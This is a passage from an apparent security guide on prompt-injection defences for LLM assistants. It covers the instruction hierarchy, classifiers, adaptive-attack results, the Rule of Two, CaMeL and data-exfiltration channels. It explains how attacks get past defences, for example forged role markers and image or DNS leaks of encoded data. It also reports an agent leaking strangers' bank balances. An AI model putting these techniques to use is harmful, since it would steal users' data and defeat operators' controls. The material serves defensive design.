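Model developers can also train a model to rank its sources of instructions and favour the higher-ranked source when instructions conflict. This ranking is called the instruction hierarchy. OpenAI's order, from highest to lowest priority, is system (the model's provider), developer, user and tool (anything returned by a lookup or web search).

In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) define the ranking of instructions as a series of filters on the set of all possible responses. The first filter keeps only the responses that satisfy the system's instructions. The second keeps only those that also satisfy the developer's instructions, unless none do, in which case the developer's instructions are ignored. The same rule then applies to the user's instructions and finally to the tool's.

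Suppose the records assistant's developer has told the model to discuss only the customer who wrote in. If the enquiry contains an instruction to list other customers, the model should ignore it because it conflicts with the developer's instruction. A request to answer in Spanish doesn't conflict with anything, so the model can follow it. Unfortunately, the same is true of an instruction to add an image to the draft, unless the developer thought to forbid images. The rule only settles conflicts, so an attacker may get around it by choosing an instruction that doesn't conflict with the developer's.

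OpenAI trained GPT-5 Mini to follow simple rules, such as keeping a PIN secret or avoiding a certain word. During training, a second model, which had no safety guardrails, wrote messages meant to get each rule broken, tried them on the current version of GPT-5 Mini and revised them. A short program, not another model, checked whether the response obeyed the rule, which made it harder for GPT-5 Mini to earn rewards by exploiting grading errors.

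Guo and colleagues then paid 127 people to attack the models, with a bounty for success. The attackers could refine their attacks and averaged between 33 and 52 attempts per task.

| Model attacked | Share of tasks broken | Share of attempts that worked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| After training | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| After training, with an output monitor | 7.1% | 0.2% |

The output monitor was the same model, asked to check each response for violations. These are good results against people who were trying hard, but the tasks resembled those used in training and none involved a planted email or database record. On an internal test of prompt injection against agents, training raised the share of attacks the model resisted from 44% to 100%, though the test used a fixed set of attacks. The trained model did slightly worse on a measure of user preference and in comparisons of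 everyday chat answers.

*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) separates failures in which a model overlooks the relevant instruction from those in which it notices the instruction but ranks it wrongly, and those in which it reasons correctly but still gives a forbidden answer. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes commercial models' ranking of instructions as still brittle in recent evaluations.

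The ranking also depends on correct labels. The ChatInject attack forges the chat template's role markers inside tool output, so that a stranger's text looks like a message from someone more trusted. *When Context Gets Root* concludes that correct labelling is a security requirement, because training gives more influence to any text with a trusted label. In the records assistant, the application code decides where to put the enquiry. If a programmer pastes it into the developer's message, this training will make the model more likely to obey any instructions it contains.

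### Screening text with classifiers and deny-lists

A classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that labels text as safe or suspicious. A company can place one in front of the main model to screen enquiries or behind it to screen drafts, without changing the main model.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested four of these products and found that successful attacks often looked like routine office text, such as a company policy about logging calendar changes. A classifier that flagged every such sentence would also block many legitimate messages. Two of the products already blocked so much that an assistant built on Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, down from 74%.

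Other detectors check for a change in the model's behaviour. MELON, for instance, runs the model twice, once with the user's real request and once with a harmless request to summarise the same material. If both runs make the same tool call, the call probably came from the material rather than the user. An attacker who knows this can write an injection that triggers no tool call when the task is a summary.

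Deny-lists are the crudest option. The application searches for known phrases and rejects any text that contains one. David C advises being wary of them because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. The automated attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second* tried other languages, misspellings, poems and computer encodings without anyone suggesting these. A lack of matches is therefore very weak evidence that a text is safe, though a match may still be worth logging as a sign that somebody is experimenting with attacks.

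### What happened when attackers adapted

Nasr and colleagues, whose team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences. The original papers reported attack success rates close to zero for most of them. The team argued that those figures came from attacks written before the defence existed, or from generic automated attacks with small budgets, whereas a real attacker can study the defence and adapt to it.

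The researchers' main method against prompt-injection defences was an automated search. A language model wrote candidate injections, and the researchers inserted each one into the material the defended assistant would read. Another model graded the result from 1 to 10, and the program returned the better attempts to the first model to improve, up to 800 times. For some other defences, the researchers used reinforcement learning, which updates the attacking model after each batch of attempts.

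The table gives results from AgentDojo, a simulated workplace with email, chat and travel tools. "Fixed" is a standard attack that comes with AgentDojo, and "adapted" is the automated search.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adapted | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Repeating the user's request after the untrusted text | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
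| Protect AI (classifier) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard (classifier) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard (classifier) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| Model Armor (classifier) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The other five defences did no better. StruQ trains a model to recognise special tokens that separate instructions from data, and the adapted attack beat it in every case tested, usually by imitating a system message in ordinary words. The attack success rate against Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 trained to resist injection, rose from a reported 2% to 96%. Data Sentinel, which checks whether untrusted text distracts a second model from repeating a secret word, failed against attacks that redefined the task. Attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers, both of which target jailbreaks.

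The results for GPT-5 Mini with no defence are perhaps the most useful to someone writing a baseline. A company that ran only the fixed attack would have recorded a perfect score for the model, even though the adapted attack succeeded three times out of four.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that defences based on prompting, such as spotlighting, leave a model no more robust than it is without them. That seems too harsh for GPT-5 Mini, where spotlighting reduced the success rate of adapted attacks from 75% to 47%, although they ran each search only once and report a lot of variation between runs. They also describe a version of spotlighting that uses delimiters, which its inventors had already advised against, so the result is weaker evidence about datamarking with random markers.

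The attackers in these tests could also see the assistant's output and the classifiers' confidence scores, whereas a stranger at the web form sees only the reply that a member of staff chooses to send. But the records assistant runs on a downloaded model, so an attacker who found out which one could download it too and test attacks on it in private. On Gemini 2.5 Pro without defences, half of the successful searches needed no more than 13 attempts.

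People did even better than the search. More than 500 took part in a contest with $20,000 in prizes, and at least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios where a direct comparison was possible, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. The study left out designs in which ordinary code fixes the plan before the model reads any untrusted text. Most of the attacks would have been bound to fail against these designs, which belong with limits enforced by code.

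### What models achieved in 2026

Models have improved a great deal since that study, at least on their makers' tests. In August 2026 OpenAI published results from testing GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-Red, its automated attacker. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), direct attacks succeeded about 0.05% of the time and indirect ones 3.77%. The higher rate matters more for the records assistant, which is mainly exposed to indirect attacks.

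A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that the model resisted indirect attacks in 99.79% of queries. The card also includes a test by Gray Swan, an outside company that specialises in attacking AI systems. The test used 1,810 attacks involving coding, computer use and other tools. Gray Swan estimated that an attacker making 15 attempts at a scenario had an 8.5% chance of succeeding at least once against Astra and a 27.0% chance against GPT-5.6 Sol.

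Both results probably overstate Astra's robustness somewhat. OpenAI trained Astra against the same kind of automated attacker used in the internal test. Gray Swan's attacks came from contests held in the first months of 2026, well before Astra's release, so their writers probably didn't tailor them to Astra. Holding those attacks to an 8.5% success rate is impressive progress, but an attacker who studied Astra might succeed more often.

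Results also vary with what the model is doing. According to VentureBeat, none of 200 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, in a restricted coding environment. When the model controlled a computer through its screen, a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Extra safeguards lowered that chance to 57.1%. A buyer who saw only the coding result would greatly underestimate the risk of letting the model control a computer.

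Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes the model as the company's most robust so far on an external test of indirect injection. Anthropic tested it with a fallback in which a classifier can block a request and pass it to an older model. The result therefore applies to the model and its safeguards together, and a company that uses different safeguards should not expect the same rate.

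None of this applies directly to the records assistant, because the company runs a downloaded model. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, the adapted attack succeeded every time against the downloadable Llama 3.3 and 96% of the time against the hardened Meta SecAlign version. Newer downloadable models may well resist attacks better, but the company will have to test the one it uses.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

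It is much harder to say how often real attackers use prompt injection. In March 2024 Hines and colleagues described incidents of indirect injection as relatively minor and confined to researchers. In December 2025 David C wrote that attacks were "regularly reported" in systems that use generative AI, but the post gives no count and does not separate criminal attacks from researchers' demonstrations. A vulnerability record, such as the one for Amazon's Kiro Web, is not evidence of an attack.

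The laboratories' percentages are not enough to estimate a company's risk. They measure how often an injection attempt succeeds in a test, but the risk also depends on how many people try and what they could gain.

Real attacks may also go unnoticed. If an injected enquiry makes the records assistant look up an extra customer, the log shows an ordinary lookup by an authorised account. David C recommends recording enough to spot this, potentially including the model's full input and output as well as its tool calls, and watching for failed calls, since an attacker will probably need several tries. Even if attacks are rare now, they may become more common. SQL injection attacks peaked more than a decade after they were first described, and David C fears a similar wave of breaches as companies build generative AI into most of their applications.

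### What a baseline can require

The evidence supports combining several of these defences, but adding layers does not always improve safety. When Guo and colleagues added common protections to their already trained model, most improved robustness slightly but reduced capability more, and some made both worse. An output monitor did slow down attackers who adapted. Nasr and colleagues got past combinations of classifiers as well as single ones. A company therefore has to test the combination it runs.

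For the records assistant, the baseline could require the following:

1. Application code gives every enquiry the least trusted role the model supports, never places it in the developer's message, and removes any copies of the chat template's markers from it. An assessor can check this by reading an assembled prompt.
2. The application marks the enquiry with a symbol chosen at random for each request, unless tests show that this makes the company's model worse.
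3. A classifier or output monitor screens the text, and the company records how many test attacks it stops and how many genuine enquiries it blocks.
4. No defence that depends on a model's judgement is the only barrier to a harmful action. For each tool and each outbound channel, the company names a limit in ordinary code that would hold even if the model obeyed the attacker.
5. Before signing, the named owner of the residual risk sees the measured attack success rate and a description of the worst that a successful injection could do. The owner signs again whenever the model, the chat template or the tools change.

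The fourth requirement will probably cause the most arguments, because a supplier with a 99.79% score will ask why the customer needs anything more. The reason is that an attacker can send a thousand enquiries through the web form at almost no cost and needs only one to work.

The owner must also be free to refuse the remaining risk. David C advises that a system whose security cannot tolerate that risk may not be a good use for a language model. The company could refuse the risk and still keep the records assistant by having the model draft replies from the enquiry alone and staff add the customer's details.

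## Limiting what a misled model can read and do

If an injected enquiry gets past every defence inside the model and the records assistant does whatever the attacker wants, the harm depends on what data the model can reach and which of its outputs other software will act on. The company decides both. The limits it sets are deterministic controls, which ordinary code enforces whatever the model outputs. An attacker therefore can't get past them by rewording the enquiry.

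These limits will sometimes block legitimate requests as well as an attacker's. One of the strictest designs stopped every attack in a published test but left nearly half of the ordinary tasks unfinished. The records assistant is less affected because it does the same few things for every enquiry and doesn't need most of the freedom that makes a misled model dangerous.

### Mapping what an attacker would gain

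David C advises developers to judge the impact of an injection by imagining that the attacker has direct access to the model's tools. For the records assistant, that means a stranger with a search box over the whole customer database. A company can work this out for any system by making three lists:

1. every input to the model, with everyone who could have written it;
2. all the data the model can read, including data that its accounts can reach but that it never normally uses;
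3. everything that its output can change, send or display.

Text that mixes several sources needs a rule of its own, and Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, provide one. Anyone who could write to any of the sources may have influenced the result, but only people who may read all of the sources should see it. The first two lists for the records assistant then look like this:

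| Text | Who could have written it | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's instructions | The company's programmers | Anyone, if they contain no secrets |
| Enquiry | Anyone on the internet | Staff and the sender |
| Record of customer 4127 | Staff, and the customer for some fields | Staff and customer 4127 |
| Draft reply | All of the above | Staff, and customer 4127 if that customer sent the enquiry |

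The third row is easy to get wrong because a customer who can edit their address online can put instructions in the address field, even though the record comes from the company's own database. The "if" in the last row is also a problem because nobody has checked who sent the enquiry.

The third list has three items: the assistant can look up any customer, put text, links and images in a staff member's browser, and write words that staff may send to a stranger. Its database account has permission to read every record, but the company never meant it to read customer 5200's record to answer customer 4127. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) draws the same distinction between a valid credential and authority for a particular action, and tells security teams to verify whom an agent is acting for.

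### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", offers a quicker test. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three conditions that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. The theft fails if any one is missing. A single tool can supply all three. GitHub's official connector for AI agents, for example, could read public bug reports, which anyone can file, read private code, and publish proposed changes. Willison lists more than a dozen similar cases in commercial products since 2023 and notes that the suppliers usually fixed them by blocking the route by which data could leave.

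Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on this test. Until someone can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should be supervised, for example by a person who approves its actions. The main difference from Willison's test is in C. The Rule of Two covers an injected assistant that cancels customers' orders, which the trifecta does not cover because nothing is stolen.

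The records assistant has all three of Willison's ingredients, and some are harder to remove than others. Meta suggests that an email assistant could read messages only from trusted senders, but restricting a public web form this way would make the product useless. The company could keep customer records away from the model, but staff would then have extra work on every reply.

The way out is the easiest to remove. Showing drafts as plain text stops the image attack, and the company loses only some formatting. The reply is another way out, because it goes to whoever wrote in. The company can restrict replies to the email address on the customer's record, ignoring any address typed into the form, so a stranger posing as customer 4127 receives nothing. A few customers with new email addresses will have to telephone.

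This brings the assistant close to one of Meta's examples, an email agent with A and B that can write only to trusted recipients. It does not protect against a genuine customer who attacks the system, since that customer's address is on record. The company still has to stop the model from reading other people's records.

Both tests are good for a first look at a design, but they're coarse. Access to one customer's record and access to a million both count as private data. A design that passes can still cause harm, as Meta acknowledges, including through misinformation in the agent's response. For example, an injection could add a promise of a refund to a draft reply even if the agent can't send anything outside the system.

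### Dropping the model's privileges

David C also repeats a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from somebody, its privileges drop to that person's. A company would not give a member of the public access to its internal tools, so a model that reads email from the public should not have that access either.

Applied strictly, this rule makes the records assistant nearly useless. The sender of an enquiry is unidentified, so has no right to see any customer record. Once the model reads the enquiry, it can no longer look up the old address the customer is complaining about, and can draft little more than an apology and a promise that someone will investigate.

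Costa and colleagues at Microsoft tested something close to this rule on AgentDojo, the simulated workplace. They added code to an ordinary GPT-4o agent to block consequential actions once untrusted text had entered the conversation. With no attacker present, the agent's completion rate fell from 98.8% to 37.5% on banking tasks and from 93.3% to 20.0% on tasks in the chat program Slack. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and act on it, but the code blocked the action once the agent had read the file. The completion rate on travel tasks hardly fell, because the policy let many of the travel tools run even after the agent had read untrusted text.

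For the records assistant, one way around the problem is to raise the sender's privileges by having customers log in before they use the form. Customer 4127 is entitled to see customer 4127's record, so once that customer has logged in, the rule allows the assistant to look up that record and no other. Customers who cannot log in would get a slower reply from a person. A logged-in customer might still paste in text that someone else wrote, but an injection in that text could reach only that customer's data.

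### Fixing the actions before the model reads anything

Many assistants have to do more varied work than this. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs that share the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger a consequential action.

The simplest limit is a fixed list of actions. A furniture shop's chatbot might be able to fetch a link to the customer's last order, point to the password settings, and do nothing else. The model picks an item from the list and never sees the result, so an attacker can at worst make it pick the wrong item. However, the chatbot can't help with problems its developers did not foresee, and many customer complaints will involve such problems.

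A more flexible agent can commit to a plan before it reads untrusted data. Asked to send today's schedule to the boss, John Doe, it chooses two steps before opening the calendar: reading the calendar and emailing him. Instructions hidden in a calendar entry cannot add a third step, but they can change what the email contains. Even a short plan can be risky if its steps are powerful. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an agent that plans only to find and move files. An injection could make it find sensitive files and copy them to a public drive.

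The third main design uses two models. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed a privileged model, which takes the user's request and can use tools, and a quarantined model, which reads untrusted text and has no tools. The quarantined model's answers go into named variables. The privileged model can write "send the document to the address in variable 1" without seeing the address, and ordinary software fills it in just before the document is sent. When the quarantined model only has to classify text, its output can be restricted further. To find this month's invoices, for instance, a separate copy of the model could read each file and answer yes or no, so the most a malicious file could do is cause that copy to count it as an invoice.

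Separating the models protects the choice of actions but not the values used in them. If the quarantined model extracts Bob's email address from meeting notes, an injection in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead, and the plan will send the document there. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) formally analyses a similar failure, in which the quarantined model copies private notes into a reply and the plan sends it. The records assistant has this weakness too, because whichever model drafts the reply has to see both the stranger's enquiry and the customer's record.

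### One request through CaMeL

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, adds a check on those values. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, welcomed it as the first credible defence that did not rely on more AI. CaMeL keeps the two models, but the privileged one writes its plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. CaMeL's own interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and tags every value. According to *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), the tags record where the value came from and who may read it.

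Suppose the company extends the records assistant so that it can send routine replies itself. A member of staff types "Answer enquiry 88", and the privileged model writes something like this:

```
enquiry = get_enquiry(88)
number  = ask_quarantined("Find the customer number", enquiry)
record  = look_up_customer(number)
draft   = ask_quarantined("Draft a reply", enquiry, record)
send_reply(draft, record.email)
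```

1. The privileged model has seen only the staff member's request and a description of the tools. The enquiry cannot influence the program, because no model has read it yet.
2. The interpreter runs the first line and tags the enquiry as coming from the web form.
3. The quarantined model reads the enquiry and has to return a number. The honest answer is 4127, but planted instructions might make it return 5200. Either number inherits the web-form tag.
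4. Before the lookup, the interpreter runs the company's policy for that tool, a small function that sees the call, its arguments and their tags, and answers "allow" or "deny". This policy accepts a number from the web form only if it belongs to the customer who was logged in. It denies 5200.
5. The interpreter fetches record 4127 and tags it as readable by staff and that customer. The draft inherits the tags of both the enquiry and the record.
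6. Before sending, another policy checks that the recipient is among the people who may read the draft. Customer 4127 is, so the reply goes out. If the recipient had been an unknown address, the policy could have refused or asked the member of staff.

The protection here depends mostly on the policies, which the company has to write. If the company had allowed any customer number at step 4, CaMeL would have looked up customer 5200.

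### What CaMeL achieves and what gets past it

Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, put CaMeL's completion rate on AgentDojo at 67% under its strict policy. A later test shows how much of the cost comes from the policies. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with its policies off and on, alongside Randori, an agent of their own. These are the results with GPT-5.2:

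| System | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacked runs in which the attack failed |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | 66.7% | 239 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policies on | 37.5% | 231 of 231 |
| Randori | 75.0% | 430 of 432 |

The completion rates are imprecise because the suite has only 16 tasks, and Garby and colleagues ran each one three times. Some of CaMeL's runs under attack never finished, and the table excludes them.

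In the AgentDojo test, the policies prevented nearly half the tasks from being completed and stopped one attack in 240, but the attacks were the benchmark's fixed ones, which are weak. About two-thirds of the pairings of task and attack required an action that would never appear in the plan, so the two-model design defeats them by itself. The policies matter for the remaining third, when an attacker has adapted the injection well enough to fool the quarantined model, and the test provides little evidence about that case.

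With the policies off, one attack got through when the task was to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a program with a branch for every tool so that it could carry out whatever the file asked for, which gave control to the file's author.

Tracking sources cannot settle that kind of request. If a user says "pay the bill in this file" and an attacker has replaced the bill, the payment the user asked for is also the one the attacker wanted. Both successful attacks on Randori in the table were of this type, and Garby and colleagues note that four independent systems, including CaMeL, have the same limit or a closely related one.

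CaMeL also does not check whether text is true, so the draft in the trace could have included a promise of a refund to customer 4127. Tallam and Miller point out that it does not inspect the final output people see either. A staff member is allowed to read record 4127, so a policy based on permitted readers would not stop a draft containing a malicious image address.

A program's choices can also leak information. If a program sends an email only when an account balance is high, the email reveals something about the balance whatever it contains. CaMeL blocks the obvious version of this leak, but Garby and colleagues found that a variable can still reveal a secret by staying unchanged, because CaMeL tags a variable when the program changes it but not when the program skips the change. They also found that CaMeL's retry loop runs outside the tracking, so someone who could see whether each attempt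 failed might recover a secret one bit at a time. These leaks require a program with a particular structure, and the attacker doesn't write the program, so they matter much less for the records assistant than a badly written policy.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect. Their plans need branches for whatever might appear, such as a cookie banner, and an attacker can draw a fake banner to send the agent down a chosen branch. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), checks by additional models struggled to tell fake banners from real ones without disrupting normal work.

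This design also uses more tokens than an undefended agent. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens for the median AgentDojo task. The privileged model must also be given the format of each tool's output in advance, because it writes code to process results it will never see. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes documenting these formats as a modest, one-time task.

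### Later designs that recover lost tasks

Most of CaMeL's successors try to allow some of the tasks that strict rules block. The Microsoft team's system, FIDES, hides a value from the planning model only if the value is less trustworthy than what the model has already read. The planner can also ask a quarantined model a yes-or-no question, such as whether an email requests a meeting, and a policy can let the answer through because a single yes or no is too short to contain instructions. Even without these yes-or-no questions, FIDES completed 52.5% of banking tasks and 47.6% of Slack tasks with its policies on, compared with 37.5% and 20.0% for the ordinary agent under similar rules. Costa and colleagues counted no genuine successful injections against it.

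Randori recovers lost task completions by allowing exceptions. While writing the plan, before any outside text arrives, the model can mark a particular use of untrusted data as acceptable, such as taking a payee's details from a file. It also tests the plan in a simulated bank first. With another model, Qwen3.7-plus, removing the exceptions cut the completion rate from 75.0% to 62.5%. The exceptions also let the two replaced-file attacks through. Randori's interpreter has a computer-checked proof that rules out the leaks the Randori paper reports in CaMeL, but the proof does not establish whether an exception was wise.

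Nikolaou and colleagues do some of the checking before the plan runs. In one of their examples, a security team's assistant needs approval before it disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeL would detect a missing approval only when it reached that step, after a long and expensive investigation. CaMeLoT examines every path through the plan beforehand, rejects the plan if any path lacks the approval, and shows the model the faulty path so that it can try again. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) improves the plans themselves by merging five candidates into one. With merged plans, 27 of the 55 tasks that had needed several attempts with a single plan succeeded on the first attempt.

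A company may be able to limit what an agent does without changing the agent itself. *NOMOS* (2026) turns the organisation's written policies into a gate that checks each tool call. On one AgentDojo suite, the gate cut the attack success rate from 46.5% to zero but lowered ordinary task completion by 8.3 percentage points. Choosing a set of permitted tools at the start of each task let 11.8% of attacks succeed. It also lowered completion by 20.8 points, because the filter removed tools that the task needed. The zero applies only to the attack and policies in that test, and a gate's protection is limited by the quality of its policies.

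### When a person has to approve

Meta's rule allows an agent to have all three properties if a person approves its actions, and CaMeL can ask the user when a policy can't decide. Approval works best when the reviewer already knows what the right action is. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider approval reasonable for a desktop email assistant, where the user has just asked for the message and can read it before it is sent. They expect it to be harder over a voice interface, and to work poorly for an assistant that issues system commands, because most users wouldn't understand the commands. Even a careful reviewer can miss stolen data encoded in invisible characters.

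The approval must also apply to the action the agent takes. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) addresses the case where an agent gets approval for one request and then alters it. The system computes a code from the recipient, contents and other details of the approved request. A separate program, the only one that can send anything, recomputes the code just before sending and refuses to send if the code differs or if the approval is too old or already used.

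People who see too many permission requests may stop reading them. Willison warns that users who are constantly asked for permission will end up agreeing to everything, and cites Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged. Meta lists a user "blindly confirming" a warning among the ways its own rule can fail. These concerns are plausible, but they rest on argument and anecdote. None of these sources, nor Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, measured how often people approve an injected action, so a baseline has no figure to rely on.

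The usual remedy is to ask the user for approval less often. Tallam and Miller suggest letting an agent read unrestricted data freely, asking for a light confirmation when untrusted data affects a change within the user's own files, and requiring strict approval for anything irreversible or visible to outsiders. *PACE* (2026) describes a system called RTBAS that asks the user only when its automatic checks cannot establish that an action is safe.

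In the records assistant, the staff member who edits and sends each reply is the approver. They are fairly well placed to judge each draft, because they have read the enquiry and can see whether the draft answers it. But someone who has sent two hundred harmless drafts in a week may skim the next one. The company can check for this by occasionally planting a test draft containing an invented customer's details and counting how many staff try to send it.

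### Choosing a design

The table sets out what each design leaves to an attacker who has fooled the model.

| Design | What the attacker can still do | What the company loses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of actions | Trigger the wrong item on the list | Requests that nobody foresaw |
| Plan made before reading | Corrupt the contents of planned actions | Tasks in which the next step depends on what the model reads |
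| Two models, no tags | Put false values into planned actions | Much the same, plus the cost of extra model calls |
| CaMeL with strict policies | Falsify text, or exploit whatever the policies permit | Nearly half of banking tasks in one test, and time spent writing policies |
| Human approval | Anything the reviewer misses | Staff time |

A company can estimate the loss in advance by sampling its real tasks and counting how many have steps that depend on untrusted text. Costa and colleagues did this for AgentDojo and found such steps in 5% of the email and calendar tasks and 43.8% of the banking tasks. An office assistant could therefore plan ahead and lose very little, but a banking assistant would lose a great deal or need exceptions.

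How much usefulness to give up for security depends on the harm an attack could do. If the worst result is a misfiled invoice, a plan made in advance is probably enough. If the agent can pay money to strangers or release a whole database, the company should check the values in each action as well as the choice of action, and accept that some useful tasks will fail. For a task like "pay the bill in this file", the only real protection is a check by someone who knows what the bill should be.

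The records assistant needs none of the advanced designs, because its steps never vary. The company can remove the model's lookup tool. The customer logs in, ordinary code fetches that customer's record without the payment details, and the model receives the enquiry and the record and returns plain text. Staff check the draft and send it to the address on file. A successful injection then produces a misleading draft about the attacker's own account. An assessor can confirm most of this in an afternoon by logging in as one test customer, asking for another's record, and checking that the code blocks the request.

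## Stopping data from leaving through the model's outputs

The simplified records assistant has few outbound channels left, because it shows drafts as plain text and staff send each reply to the address on file. Most commercial assistants also display images, write documents, run code and post messages, and each of these features gives data another way out. A baseline can close several of these channels completely with modest inconvenience to users. The others require filters, and researchers got past filters in Salesforce and Microsoft products several times in 2025 and 2026.

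### How each channel carries data

A web address can carry data because whatever follows the domain goes to the server as part of the request. If a model writes an address that ends in a customer's phone number, the server's owner can read the number in a log. With an ordinary link, this happens only when somebody clicks. Willison (2024), in *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection*, describes an attack on Slack's search assistant that uses this method. The security company PromptArmor found that an attacker could make the assistant show a link with private data in its address, such as a secret key from a private channel.

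Images can leak data without a click, as the attack on the records assistant's drafts showed. Zenity, a company that researches the security of AI agents, traces this technique to June 2023, when Johann Rehberger demonstrated it on a Bing agent. Researchers call an attack zero-click if it needs no action by the victim, although the victim may still have to use the assistant for ordinary work.

Data can also leak through domain lookups, which are easier to overlook. Before a program can contact a server by name, it has to look up the server's numerical address in the domain name system (DNS). The company's resolver, the machine that handles these lookups, forwards them to a name server that the domain's owner controls. If an attacker owns attacker.example, a lookup of "4127.attacker.example" delivers the number 4127 to the attacker, even if a firewall then blocks the connection.

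A model that can send emails or call other tools can leak data in the text of a message, a calendar invitation or a comment on a support ticket. The attacker needs read access to the place where the tool writes, which may be inside the company's own systems.

Some assistants also write and run programs, for example to draw a chart from a spreadsheet. If the program can reach the network, it can send out whole files, compressing or encrypting them first.

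The main risk from saved memory is a delayed leak. An injection in Monday's email can store an instruction that takes effect on Friday, in a conversation that contains no untrusted content. If several users share a memory, one person's data can also appear in another's answers.

Finally, the answer itself can leak data if the wrong person sees it. *Guarding the Agentic Conversation* (Joseph, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) reports that during testing, the agent Muse disclosed strangers' bank balances in the middle of a chat about fishing.

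### How much one request can carry

The HTTP standard sets no maximum length for a web address, but it recommends that software support addresses up to at least 8,000 bytes long. If the attacker's domain and other fixed parts take up 50 characters, 7,950 are left for data. Base64 encoding packs three bytes into four characters, so one address can carry 7,950 × 3/4, or about 5,960 bytes. A 10,000-byte customer record would need two addresses.

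A domain lookup carries much less. A full domain name can have at most 253 characters, with no more than 63 between dots. After the dots and the ending "attacker.example", 233 characters are left, and numbering the pieces of the stolen data might use four of those. Lookups ignore case, so the attacker would probably use base32, which stores five bits per character. One lookup could then carry 229 × 5/8, or 143 bytes.

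| Route | Data carried by one request | Requests for a 10-kilobyte record |
|---|---|---|
| Web address of 8,000 characters | 5,962 bytes | 2 |
| Web address of 2,000 characters | 1,462 bytes | 7 |
| Web address of 200 characters | 112 bytes | 90 |
| Domain lookup | 143 bytes | 70 |

These are upper limits, because a model that has to encode a long record without running code may garble it, and an attacker might prefer to copy plain text into the address.

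Even so, size limits are a weak defense. A cap of 200 characters would break many legitimate links, such as those to shared documents, and one draft could still contain 90 invisible images. If the company also allowed only one image per draft, the attacker would still get 112 bytes each time. That is enough for a name, a phone number and a street address, which may be all the attacker wants.

Keyword filters look for recognisable strings, such as "password" or a 16-digit card number, so they miss data that has been encoded. Adversa AI's *Grok chat history leak* (2026) describes an attack that hid its instructions from view in a similar way. The attacker sent them encrypted, and the chatbot Grok decrypted them in its own sandbox, an isolated environment for running code. The attack leaked full chat histories. A model that can run code to decrypt instructions can presumably encrypt data as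 well.

An address can even convey information without containing any customer data. An attacker could prepare a thousand harmless-looking image addresses and have the model choose among them, so that each choice reveals three digits. Two such images would reveal a six-digit security code. Scanning the text would not find the code because the code isn't in it, so the only reliable check for a filter is where the request is going.

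### Leaks that need no planted instructions

Data can also leak without prompt injection, because a model can memorise parts of its training data and repeat them word for word. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini and colleagues got the early model GPT-2 to output real people's names, phone numbers and email addresses. A model is more likely to repeat text that appears many times in its training data.

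The laboratory that released the records assistant's model never had the company's customer records, so the model can't have memorised them. It could memorise customer details if the company trained it further on old replies to improve its tone. A permission check could not protect those details, because they would be in the model file and any user might extract them. The baseline can forbid such training unless everyone with access to the model is also allowed to read the records. The company could instead train the model on replies with invented names and addresses, which would teach the tone just as well.

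System prompts, the developer's standing instructions to the model, can leak too. A user who asks in the right way can often get a model to repeat them, and training makes this harder but does not prevent it. The practical rule is to leave out anything that would do harm if made public, including passwords, access keys and customers' names. This rule does not inconvenience users, and an assessor can check it by reading the prompt.

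Over-broad retrieval is probably the most likely cause of an accidental leak in an office. Suppose an assistant searches the company's files using its own account, which has broad access. A junior employee asks an innocent question about pay bands, and the answer quotes a manager's salary review. The model did what it was asked to do, but the search returned a file that the employee should not be able to see.

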